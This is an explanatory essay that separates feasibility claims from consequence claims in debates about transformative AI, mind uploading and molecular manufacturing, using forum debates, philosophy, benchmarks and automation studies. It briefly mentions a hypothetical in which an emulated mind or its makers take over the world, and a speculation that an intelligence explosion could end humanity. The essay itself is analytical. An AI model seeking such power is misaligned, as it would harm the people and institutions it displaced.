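# Whether a technology can be built and what would follow if it were: two questions in debates about transformative AI

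## The two kinds of claim and the questions between them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Debates about it involve two kinds of claim, as do debates about other technologies that are still mainly theoretical, such as machines that assemble products molecule by molecule or computer copies of human brains. A *feasibility claim* is a scientific or engineering claim that people could build a technology with stated abilities under stated conditions. A *consequence claim* is a claim about what would happen to people, institutions or the economy if the technology existed. The two need different evidence, and a person can accept either one while rejecting the other. In practice, people mix them, often in a single sentence, and those who believe they are disputing one point are sometimes disputing two.

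### An exchange about general and specialised algorithms

In the summer of 2012, for example, members of LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI, discussed a blog essay by Nick Szabo in the thread *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012). Szabo, a computer scientist with a background in security and digital money, had criticized what he called Pascal's scams, movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes with enormous stakes. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. Szabo complained that the low probabilities in such cases reflect poor evidence, whereas the odds in a lottery are known.

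Szabo joined the discussion as nickLW and explained why he thought general AI was highly unlikely to have extreme consequences. He wrote that, for basic reasons of economics and computer science, specialised algorithms are generally far superior to general ones. The good and bad effects of computing therefore arrive task by task, and people can deal with each as it comes. Another commenter asked him to suppose that humans still do many jobs because nobody has yet invented the specialised algorithms for them, and that someone then produces a mind smarter than any human, such as a computer copy of the mathematician John von Neumann running at ten times human speed. Many people might lose their jobs at once, and at the extreme the copy or its makers might take over the world. The commenter asked why that was not worth worrying about. This was probably Wei Dai, the programmer behind a popular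 cryptography library, who had disputed the same matter with Szabo on the forum that July.

A third participant gave a different kind of answer. This person wrote that people who work with preserved brains every day doubt that anyone could in practice scan one and run it on a computer, so the scenario might not deserve serious attention. The questioner replied that there might be other ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's). The questioner added that, in any case, Szabo's point about specialised algorithms seemed to be "a separate argument from whether AGIs are feasible".

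The reply was right, because whether Szabo is correct about specialisation does not depend on whether anyone ever copies a brain. The copy of von Neumann was an illustration in a dispute about consequences, but the third participant had assessed it as an engineering proposal. Szabo himself accepted in the same thread that people would some day build an AGI, but he wrote that it would be extremely inferior to the algorithms then available for any particular task.

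An objection to that forecast has to concern what an AGI would do once it existed. Several commenters objected that a general system can choose or invent a specialised algorithm when it needs one. Szabo answered that choosing algorithms well is itself a specialty, and that specialties multiply as markets grow. His critic then asked why evolution produced humans if specialists always win, and suggested that specialised algorithms are hard to invent, so often none is available. This seems the best point on either side, since Szabo's comparison holds only where the specialised algorithm already exists. Later experience also counts against Szabo's view, since general-purpose language models have displaced many purpose-built programs for translating and classifying text, though a chess engine still beats them at chess.

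Szabo's phrase "very improbable outcomes" helped cause the confusion. An outcome can be improbable because nobody can build the machine or because little would happen if somebody did. The word "improbable" fits both reasons, and listeners tend to assume the speaker means the one they already believe.

### Five questions in a chain

Between "people could build this" and "we must do something about it" there are several steps. Laid out in order, the questions are:

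1. Can anyone build it?
2. Will anyone build it, and if so who, and when?
3. What follows if it exists?
4. Is that good?
5. What should anyone do about it?

A feasibility claim answers question 1 and a consequence claim answers question 3. The other questions are easy to skip, and a yes to one of them does not imply a yes to the next.

People may be able to build a technology and still not build it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that machines will come to exceed human intelligence, but he qualified every step of the argument with "absent defeaters". He used "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, whether a disaster such as nuclear war, a lack of inclination, or a deliberate decision to prevent the work. He did not think that facts about AI alone could rule these out. He also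 admitted that the line between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it is blurred. If a project fails for lack of resources, one observer may say that people had the capacity but circumstances stopped them from using it, and another that they never had it.

The date when someone builds a technology doesn't determine when its effects begin, either. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, casts doubt on the idea of a discrete "AGI moment". AI systems are strong in some domains and weak in others, and industries differ in the skills they need, the errors they can tolerate and the regulations they face. On this view, people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, when many of its consequences are already under way. The logical order of the five questions may therefore differ from the order of events.

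The last step, from judging that an outcome would be bad to deciding what to do, also needs its own argument. Much of the 2012 thread was about whether to give money to the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One commenter was willing to assume that the danger was real but still saw no reason to donate, because the institute very likely could not affect it. Another argued that work on AI had to offer a better chance per dollar than efforts like the asteroid search, which had located more than 90 per cent of the large asteroids that could cause a mass extinction, costing roughly $100 million. Neither remark bears on whether anyone can build an AGI.

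All five questions can arise in one sentence of ordinary commentary, as in this invented but typical example: "AGI will be here within ten years and will wipe out millions of jobs, so governments must act now." "Will be here within ten years" means both that people can build AGI and that somebody will by then. The loss of millions of jobs is a claim about consequences, and it depends on how employers respond as well as on what the machine can do. The speaker assumes, without saying so, that this loss would be bad, but someone who looked forward to a life without work might welcome it. "Governments must act" is a recommendation, and it assumes that governments can do something that would help. A reader who answers "nonsense" might be rejecting any one of these claims, so two readers who give that answer may agree on nothing else.

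The line between feasibility and consequence falls within the factual part of the dispute, not between facts and values. Whether anyone can build the technology, whether anyone will, and what would follow are all factual questions, however hard they are to answer. Values enter openly when people ask whether the result is good, and deciding what to do requires both facts and values. Szabo and his critics could have agreed completely about what makes a future good and still have disagreed about specialised algorithms. Judging feasibility requires mostly physics, chemistry, neuroscience and computer science, while judging consequences requires mostly economics, history and the study of institutions, and expertise in one gives nobody much authority in the other.

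### Three technologies

Three proposals come up again and again in these debates.

Strong AI here means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most mental tasks. The philosopher John Searle used the term earlier for a machine that really has a mind, and argued that running a program could never be enough to give a machine one. If Searle is right, a machine might be strong AI in the first sense, doing everything a human can do, and still understand nothing. Chalmers dealt with this difficulty by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. If systems produce superintelligent outputs, he reasoned, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious. The most dramatic consequence claim about strong AI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set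 off an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument is unusual because the main consequence of the first machine is that a more capable one becomes feasible.

Molecular manufacturing is the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal to build products by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. Chemists ordinarily mix substances and let molecules meet through random motion. Drexler proposed molecular-scale machinery that would carry each reactive molecule to a chosen site and bond it there, one after another, until a larger object was complete. The feasibility claim is that such machinery could work reliably enough to make things of useful size. The consequence claims concern cheap and abundant goods, new kinds of weapons, and tiny machines that copy themselves out of control.

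Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means copying a brain's structure into a computer model that works as the brain did. The usual scheme is to scan a brain in fine detail, identify its cells and their connections, and run a model of the whole. This appeals to engineers because they would need a good model of the small parts but could remain largely ignorant of how those parts produce thought. The difficulty depends on what the copy must preserve. One participant in the *Pascal's Scams* thread observed that retrieving a particular adult's memories looked like the greatest obstacle, and that someone content with a generic brain could build it to the level of a baby and let it learn. Copying a particular person and building a generic brain are different feasibility claims, though both are called mind uploading. Either might lead to similar consequences, because a mind in software can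 run faster than a brain and its owner can make copies of it.

### Four combinations of view

Feasibility and consequences are separate matters, so a person can take four positions on any of these technologies. They may think it can be built or that it can't, and in either case they may think the consequences of building it would be momentous, for good or ill, or would not be.

Chalmers held that strong AI is feasible and that its consequences would be grave. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half. He wrote that the possible results of an intelligence explosion include a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty, and an end to the human race.

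Szabo forecast that AGI would arrive and be outclassed, so he held that strong AI is feasible and that its consequences would be slight. But he thought them slight only in the sense that AGI would make little difference to a world already transformed. Long before anyone built an AGI, he wrote, specialised software would have made humans obsolete in nearly every job, and culture would have changed beyond recognition. Every claim about consequences depends on a comparison with what would have happened anyway, which speakers seldom state.

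The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought the self-replicating molecular machines associated with Drexler's proposal were impossible to build, but he also thought their imagined consequences were grave. In 2003 he reproached Drexler for frightening children with machines that he believed could not exist. He did not say the machines would be harmless if they did exist.

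Clear examples of the remaining view, that a technology is infeasible and would not matter much anyway, are scarce, perhaps because people who hold it have little reason to write about the subject. The nearest is another remark by Szabo, quoted by Wei Dai (2012) at the head of *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, which dismissed AGI and its goals as "infeasible, irrelevant, and/or hopelessly vague" ideas. "Infeasible" is an objection about building, "irrelevant" is one about consequences, and "vague" means that there is no definite claim to assess. The "and/or" leaves open which of these objections he held. He argued only about consequences, saying that if programmers could make computers as secure against malicious software as the best encryption is against code-breakers, it would not matter how clever a program was or what its goals were. Dai replied that defenders were losing in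 every field of security except cryptography, and that achieving such strong protection seemed hopeless. Szabo's argument about the effects of AGI therefore depended on whether another technology, security of that strength, was feasible. When he restated his dismissal in the comments, he kept "infeasible" and "vague" but dropped "irrelevant".

Many well-known figures fit none of the four because they argued about only one of the two questions. Chalmers named the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose as people who denied that a computer could match the human mind. The arguments he attributed to them concern what machines can do, and don't show what the three thought would follow if they were wrong.

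The everyday labels "optimist" and "sceptic" don't separate these two kinds of claim. An "optimist" about AI may expect it soon or expect it to turn out well, and someone who expects it soon may be terrified. Michael Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, wrote that deeper understanding of the world leads to technologies with more power "to both improve and damage the world". Someone who shares that outlook can be worried about the result precisely because they are very hopeful about what engineers will achieve. "Sceptic" fits both Smalley, who thought the machines impossible, and Szabo, who thought AGI would come and be unimportant. Some people might even have applied it to Chalmers, who said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil was predicting it by 2030.

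## What a feasibility claim says and what supports it

The claim that people can build a technology has weaker and stronger versions, and adding a date makes it much stronger. Chalmers, for example, could expect human-level AI this century and still doubt that it would come within a few decades. Arguments about feasibility often go wrong when someone gives evidence for a weak version and then relies on a strong one.

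### Four grades of possibility

A technology is physically possible if the laws of nature do not rule it out, and technically possible if people could build it by some known or foreseeable method. An atom-for-atom duplicate of a human brain is physically possible, since nature already contains one such arrangement of atoms, but nobody has any idea how to assemble another. A technology is affordable if people could build it at a price somebody would pay. The most demanding claim is that a technology will meet all three conditions by a given date.

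In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) mainly criticizes ethicists who discuss a merely possible technology as though it were on its way. In a footnote, he says one source of the problem is that people who make claims about nanotechnology fail to distinguish what is consistent with the laws of nature from what humans can build. He compares this with Alasdair Urquhart's complaint that philosophers of mind argue from imaginary machines without asking how much computation those machines would need. A program that held a conversation by looking up every reply in a finished list is mathematically possible, but the list would need more entries than the universe has atoms. Saying that no law of physics forbids a technology is similarly weak support for the claim that it can be built. No law of physics forbids a bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland either, but listeners tend to take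 such statements as information about what engineers can do.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a roadmap that shaped later work on uploading. They reasoned that if brain activity is computable, a computer could in principle carry it out, but that this does not show the computation is feasible. They estimated that a model tracking every molecule in a brain would need about 10^43 operations per second. Even on the faster of the hardware trends they considered, a million dollars would not buy that much computing until 2111.

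A project can be technically possible without being affordable, and mapping a mouse's brain is an example. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that imaging all 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the computer's tracing of them would cost a further $7–21 billion. Every step could be done with known methods. A claim about affordability also needs a date, because prices fall. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, which is probably an underestimate because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

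### Natural examples, designs and demonstrations

People usually support a feasibility claim by pointing to something similar in nature, by analysing a design that nobody has built, or by building the thing and running it.

A natural example of a capability proves that it is physically possible. Human brains prove that matter can think, and can do so on about 20 watts. They don't prove that a digital computer can think, or that anyone knows how to program one to do so. Advocates of molecular manufacturing also cite a natural example, the ribosome, which is the molecular machine in every living cell that reads genetic instructions and links amino acids into proteins. It proves that molecular machinery can follow a program, but it works in water and produces only chains of amino acids, and Drexler and Smalley disagreed about what else it shows to be possible. The brain gives weaker support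 to mind uploading, because it shows only that a mind can exist in its original medium, and there is no natural case of a mind moving from one medium to another.

Where nature offers no close example, an engineer can still calculate whether a design is physically possible. Drexler calls this exploratory engineering, and *Nanosystems* (1992) is his longest work of this kind. The designer relies only on well-established physics, chooses parts that this physics can describe even if better parts might exist, leaves wide margins for error, and asks whether the machine would work if somebody assembled it. The result is a lower bound on what future engineers could do. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used this method in 1903 to show that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbital speed, more than fifty years before anyone launched a satellite.

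Such an analysis covers only the failures that the designer thought of. A design for a finished machine also doesn't include a price, a date or a design for the tools that would make it. Szabo proposed in 2007 that anyone who designs a theoretical technology should list the assumptions that nobody has tested in a laboratory and propose experiments to reduce the uncertainty. Sandberg and Bostrom quote and adopt this remedy. Szabo called it a "falsifiable design", and he thought that nobody should base an important decision on a proposal without one.

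A demonstration is the best evidence of feasibility, but only for the system demonstrated and the conditions it ran under. Observers easily assume it shows more than that, especially when they see it on video.

### Mind uploading from 2008 to 2026

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is close to a pure feasibility study, because the workshop it was based on, held in Oxford in May 2007, deliberately left out economics, ethics and theories of mind. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

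The scheme depends on an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level of detail coarser than single atoms, a modeller can ignore everything smaller and still get the behaviour right, just as an engineer can describe a computer's logic without following its electrons. They wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. This is the kind of admission Szabo wanted, because experiments could show the assumption to be false. Most workshop participants guessed that the right level lay between modelling when each neuron fires and modelling the chemical concentrations inside it. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time.

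| What the model includes | If ordinary computers set the trend | If supercomputers set the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of each neuron | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour inside each neuron | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 2087 | 2044 |

They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if reproducing electrical behaviour is enough. On the slower trend, that holds only for a buyer with a billion dollars, for whom they estimate a date of about 2049 instead of 2068.

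These dates are all for a fast enough computer, but emulating a brain also requires a model of that brain. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be processing power and money for scanning facilities. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) instead names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle in 2008 to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Yet researchers have so far recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and their models reproduce particular behaviours, not the whole animal.

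Larger brains are harder still, because researchers have to record activity in a living animal, whereas they can map wiring in dead tissue, which they can slice and image for as long as they like. The largest human sample mapped at the level of individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping whole mammalian brains hard but not fundamentally limited, but they expect complete recordings of brain activity to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. Uploading a human would therefore require a way to work out how neurons behave from how they look, which nobody has. This seems the best reason not to call human uploading "technically possible" for now, however cheap computers become.

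Neuroscientists are divided. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in *What are memories made of?*. The median respondent gave a probability of about 40 per cent that somebody could in theory create an emulation from a well-preserved brain. On the related question of whether such a brain would retain enough information to decode some memories, the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so the median of 41 per cent can mislead. The median dates for successful emulation were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists who received the survey responded, so these figures may not represent the field.

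*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* is more hopeful. It estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of the gap may come from the word "could", because this estimate depends on somebody funding the project, while the other is a guess about when it will happen.

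In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems seemed to overtake both estimates when it released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's own account of the work, is more modest. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 very simple neurons, wired according to a real fly's connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. After 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the software reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and converts it into instructions such as "walk forward". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a fly's walk, move the legs. The engineers chose some of the links between brain and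 body by hand, and the fly's visual activity was still largely "decorative".

The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises what looks like the decisive objection. The video would look much the same if a short list of rules replaced the connectome (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk), so it cannot show that the copied brain is producing the behavior. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in levels. The post responds that several earlier models built on connectomes would then count as partial uploads too, and the word would no longer mean anything in particular.

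By September 2026 hobbyists were posting videos of fly brains playing computer games. Eon's model had lacked the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, but the hobbyists used a newer connectome that includes it. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the projects did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one demonstration, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said that it worked on one music track and failed on others. In some projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome made the wiring irrelevant. A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons but omits, among other things, how strong each synapse is and how long its signal takes. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon next aims to emulate a mouse brain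 within two years. The surveyed neuroscientists' median date for a mouse brain emulation was about four decades away.

### What "can do" means for AI

Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation had one advantage over AI because nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. There are now plenty of measurements of AI, but it is hard to say what each one establishes.

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, reports a "time horizon" for each model. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to those times. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) puts the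 50 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, at roughly an hour and its 80 per cent horizon at roughly a quarter of an hour. "It can do an hour's work" and "it can do fifteen minutes' work" were therefore both fair descriptions of the same results. A programmer who can check an answer in seconds may be content with 50 per cent, while a business that loses a customer with each mistake may find even 80 per cent too low. By May 2026 METR had put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

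A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles and passes on the model's moves. It scored 99.9 per cent in a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models. The higher figure matters more for a feasibility claim, which is about whether people can build a system that solves these puzzles, because the harness is part of the system they built. Neither score supports the bare statement that Astra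 "can reason like a human", which doesn't specify a task, success rate or equipment.

### Definitions with an effect built in

Some of the most common terms in the debate, including "transformative AI", describe what a machine would do to the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by the size of its effect. Under that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether transformative AI would transform society. One forecaster might expect machines to match humans at everything within five years but expect firms and governments to take a century to absorb them. Another might think the engineering will take a century. Both would give the same answer when asked when transformative AI will arrive.

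OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is mostly a claim about ability, since a system can outperform people without replacing them. But economic value depends on prices, so work that machines make cheap may no longer count as economically valuable. The definition also requires autonomy, which depends partly on how much a system's owners let it do without supervision. This rules out asking whether AGI should be autonomous or closely controlled, because a closely controlled system would not count as AGI.

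In December 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported a stranger definition. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft would then lose access to OpenAI's later technology. Under this definition, AGI would necessarily be profitable. A machine that could do every human job would fail the test if competition drove its price down to its cost, while a product that was merely popular might pass. Under new terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. These terms remove profit from the test and make less depend on the result, but the panel still needs a definition of AGI.

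Karnofsky still had good reasons to define transformative AI by its effect. He was deciding where a foundation should spend its money, and he cared about an upheaval whatever kind of machine caused it. A system might be superhuman at scientific research but very bad at running a kitchen, and it could still change the world. Defining the target by a list of abilities requires guessing which ones will matter, and such lists go out of date quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026, and even after September the ARC Prize Foundation was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

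The term "transformative AI" names a technology by its effect. The word "poison" does the same without causing confusion, because a poison such as arsenic acts directly on the body. The effects of AI, however, depend on what employers, customers and governments do, which is often the point in dispute. The term is useful for saying what one wants to prepare for, but a forecast is easier to interpret if it gives separate dates for when the technology will be built and when the upheaval will follow.

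### Conscious machines and surviving uploads

Some claims about these technologies are about neither feasibility nor consequences. The best known is about strong AI in Searle's sense, a machine that really has a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Some replied that the whole room understands, and he answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

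Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to what brain emulation would do. He objected that the program would reproduce only the pattern of the firings and leave out whatever in real brains causes understanding, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, agrees about the storm but thinks consciousness is different. He assumes that engineers can make a perfect functional copy of a brain and asks whether it would be conscious. Suppose they replace your neurons one at a time with devices that respond exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour never changes, and you go on saying that you are conscious. If your consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when a single part was replaced, which seems extremely unlikely, or fade while you sincerely insisted that nothing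 had changed. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that you would stay conscious, and he concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. A follower of Searle can reply that the argument shows only what the patient would say, and that a machine without a mind would say the same.

"Can anyone build a conscious machine?" is worded as a feasibility question, but Searle and Chalmers could watch engineers finish the machine, agree on every measurement of it, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. As Chalmers observes, nobody has a consciousness meter. The question isn't about consequences either, since any consciousness would be present while the machine runs rather than being a later event it brings about. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of possible successes ends with an emulation that has conscious experiences and one that continues the original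 person, but they marked both as involving philosophical criteria and declined to examine them.

Even if an upload is conscious, it may not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines that engineers upload Dave without harming him, so that BioDave walks home and DigiDave wakes up in the computer. BioDave seems to be Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would turn DigiDave into Dave. Some philosophers accept that it would, because they hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely continuous with them. One argument that Dave would survive is that if surgeons replaced one per cent of his brain each month, there would be no obvious month in which he died. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person survives uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate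 before undergoing a procedure that destroyed his brain.

An advertisement for uploading as a way to live forever would therefore combine an engineering claim with a philosophical one. A perfect demonstration of the engineering would not settle the philosophical claim, though it might change what people believe. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally, few will doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. That prediction is a consequence claim, and it could come true even if Searle is right.

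## What lies between a capability and its effects

An argument from "people can build this" to "society will change in this way" needs at least five more premises, and forecasters often state none of them. Somebody must have a motive to build the technology, it must be cheap enough to make and run, the law must permit it, people must adopt it, and institutions must respond as the forecaster assumes.

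The first premise held for Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, but most of the others held only partly or not at all. Both governments wanted the aircraft, and it worked well enough to carry paying passengers from 1976 to 2003. In the 1960s Boeing expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel, so it designed the 747 to be convertible to carry freight. But Concorde burned so much fuel per passenger that few people could afford a ticket, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde, and airlines continued to use the 747 for long-distance passenger travel.

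Several premises can each be likely to be true and still be unlikely to all be true. If each of the five has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. But this calculation can make a forecast seem less likely than it is, because people find ways round obstacles. If one country forbids a technology, another may allow it, and a high price gives engineers a reason to lower it.

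### Whether people build what they can

Chalmers thought the "defeaters" most likely to stop an intelligence explosion were motivational. People might not want to build the machine, or others might prevent them by legal, financial or military means. But he thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters, and he doubted that prevention could last indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop the work, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build the machine first.

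In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture is about capabilities, so it doesn't imply that anyone will build a particular machine if another would do the same job. It also sets no deadline. Nobody has credibly reported cloning a person since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but a defender of the conjecture can always answer that somebody will. Even if the conjecture is true, it therefore gives little support to a forecast for this century. Bostrom thought that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, and that they should try to get protective ones before dangerous ones.

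Critics of such claims often call them technological determinism. The term covers two ideas. One is that technology develops along its own path regardless of what people want. Bostrom's conjecture is a mild version of this idea. The other is that a technology, once it exists, determines what kind of society people have. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. The historian Lynn White argued in 1962 that the stirrup led to feudalism, because it made mounted knights effective and rulers had to grant them land to pay for their horses. Critics replied that other peoples had the stirrup without developing feudalism.

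Hardly anyone now defends the second idea in that simple form. *On Technological Determinism*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015), defended a more careful version based on competition. Each society may be free to refuse a technology, but if those that refuse it keep losing wars or markets to those that accept it, most of the societies that survive will be users. The cadets at West Point reasoned this way. On this account, people have less choice the harder they are competing, so they will have less choice about a weapon than about an airliner such as Concorde, since no country lost a war because it lacked one.

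### What the 47 per cent estimate measured

The best-known number in the debate about automation comes from a study of capability that many people read as a forecast. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to automation by computers. First, machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not, based on whether existing computer-controlled equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data.

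Frey and Osborne then used a US government database to get nine measures of what each occupation demands, covering abilities they thought would be hard for computers, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort cases, on the 70 occupations and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 could be automated. Occupations that scored above 70 per cent employed 47 per cent of American workers. Frey and Osborne call these jobs "at risk" and say they could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

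The number therefore extends the opinions of a group of experts in 2013 to occupations they had not judged. Some results are odd. Fashion models received a probability of 98 per cent, presumably because the nine measures don't record why anyone hires a model. More importantly, the study contains no estimate of wages, the price of machines, regulation or public resistance. Frey and Osborne wrote in the paper, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

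Journalists and consultants nevertheless reported that robots would take nearly half of all jobs within twenty years. In 2015 the BBC published an online tool, based on related figures for Britain, that let readers look up the chance that a machine would take their job. In 2018 Frey and Osborne wrote that people had taken their estimates to imply an employment apocalypse, which they had not intended, and that they had shown only that the potential scope of automation was vast. They added that somebody making the same estimate in 1900 would probably have reached a similar figure, since over 40 per cent of Americans then worked in agriculture and under 2 per cent do now. Most of those farm jobs did disappear, but this did not cause lasting mass unemployment. The paper's title and the phrase "at risk" must have contributed to the misreading.

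The main academic challenge to the 47 per cent was also about capability. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used survey data on individual workers' tasks rather than treating everyone in an occupation alike. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of being automatable, but only about a quarter of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The 2016 paper estimated that 9 per cent of American jobs were highly automatable. Newspapers presented the two figures as rival forecasts of unemployment, though neither study had forecast unemployment.

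### Radiologists since 2016

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The prediction is about capability, but the advice also assumes that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read scans.

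He was partly right about reading images. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings than with the usual two readers, and found 29 per cent more cancers. Yet demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa reported in *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year and that average pay had reached $520,000, about 48 per cent more than in 2015.

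Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than interpret images. One study that Mousa cites found that interpretation took only 36 per cent of their time, and the rest went to tasks such as overseeing examinations, talking to patients and other doctors, and teaching. If software took over all of the interpretation, each radiologist could handle up to 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many cases. Employment would fall only if the number of scans rose by a smaller factor, and doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper. Regulators and insurers also treat software that works alone more strictly than software that assists a doctor.

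Doctors may also fail to benefit from a good tool they have. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists predictions from software that was more accurate than nearly two-thirds of them. On average, their diagnoses didn't improve, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

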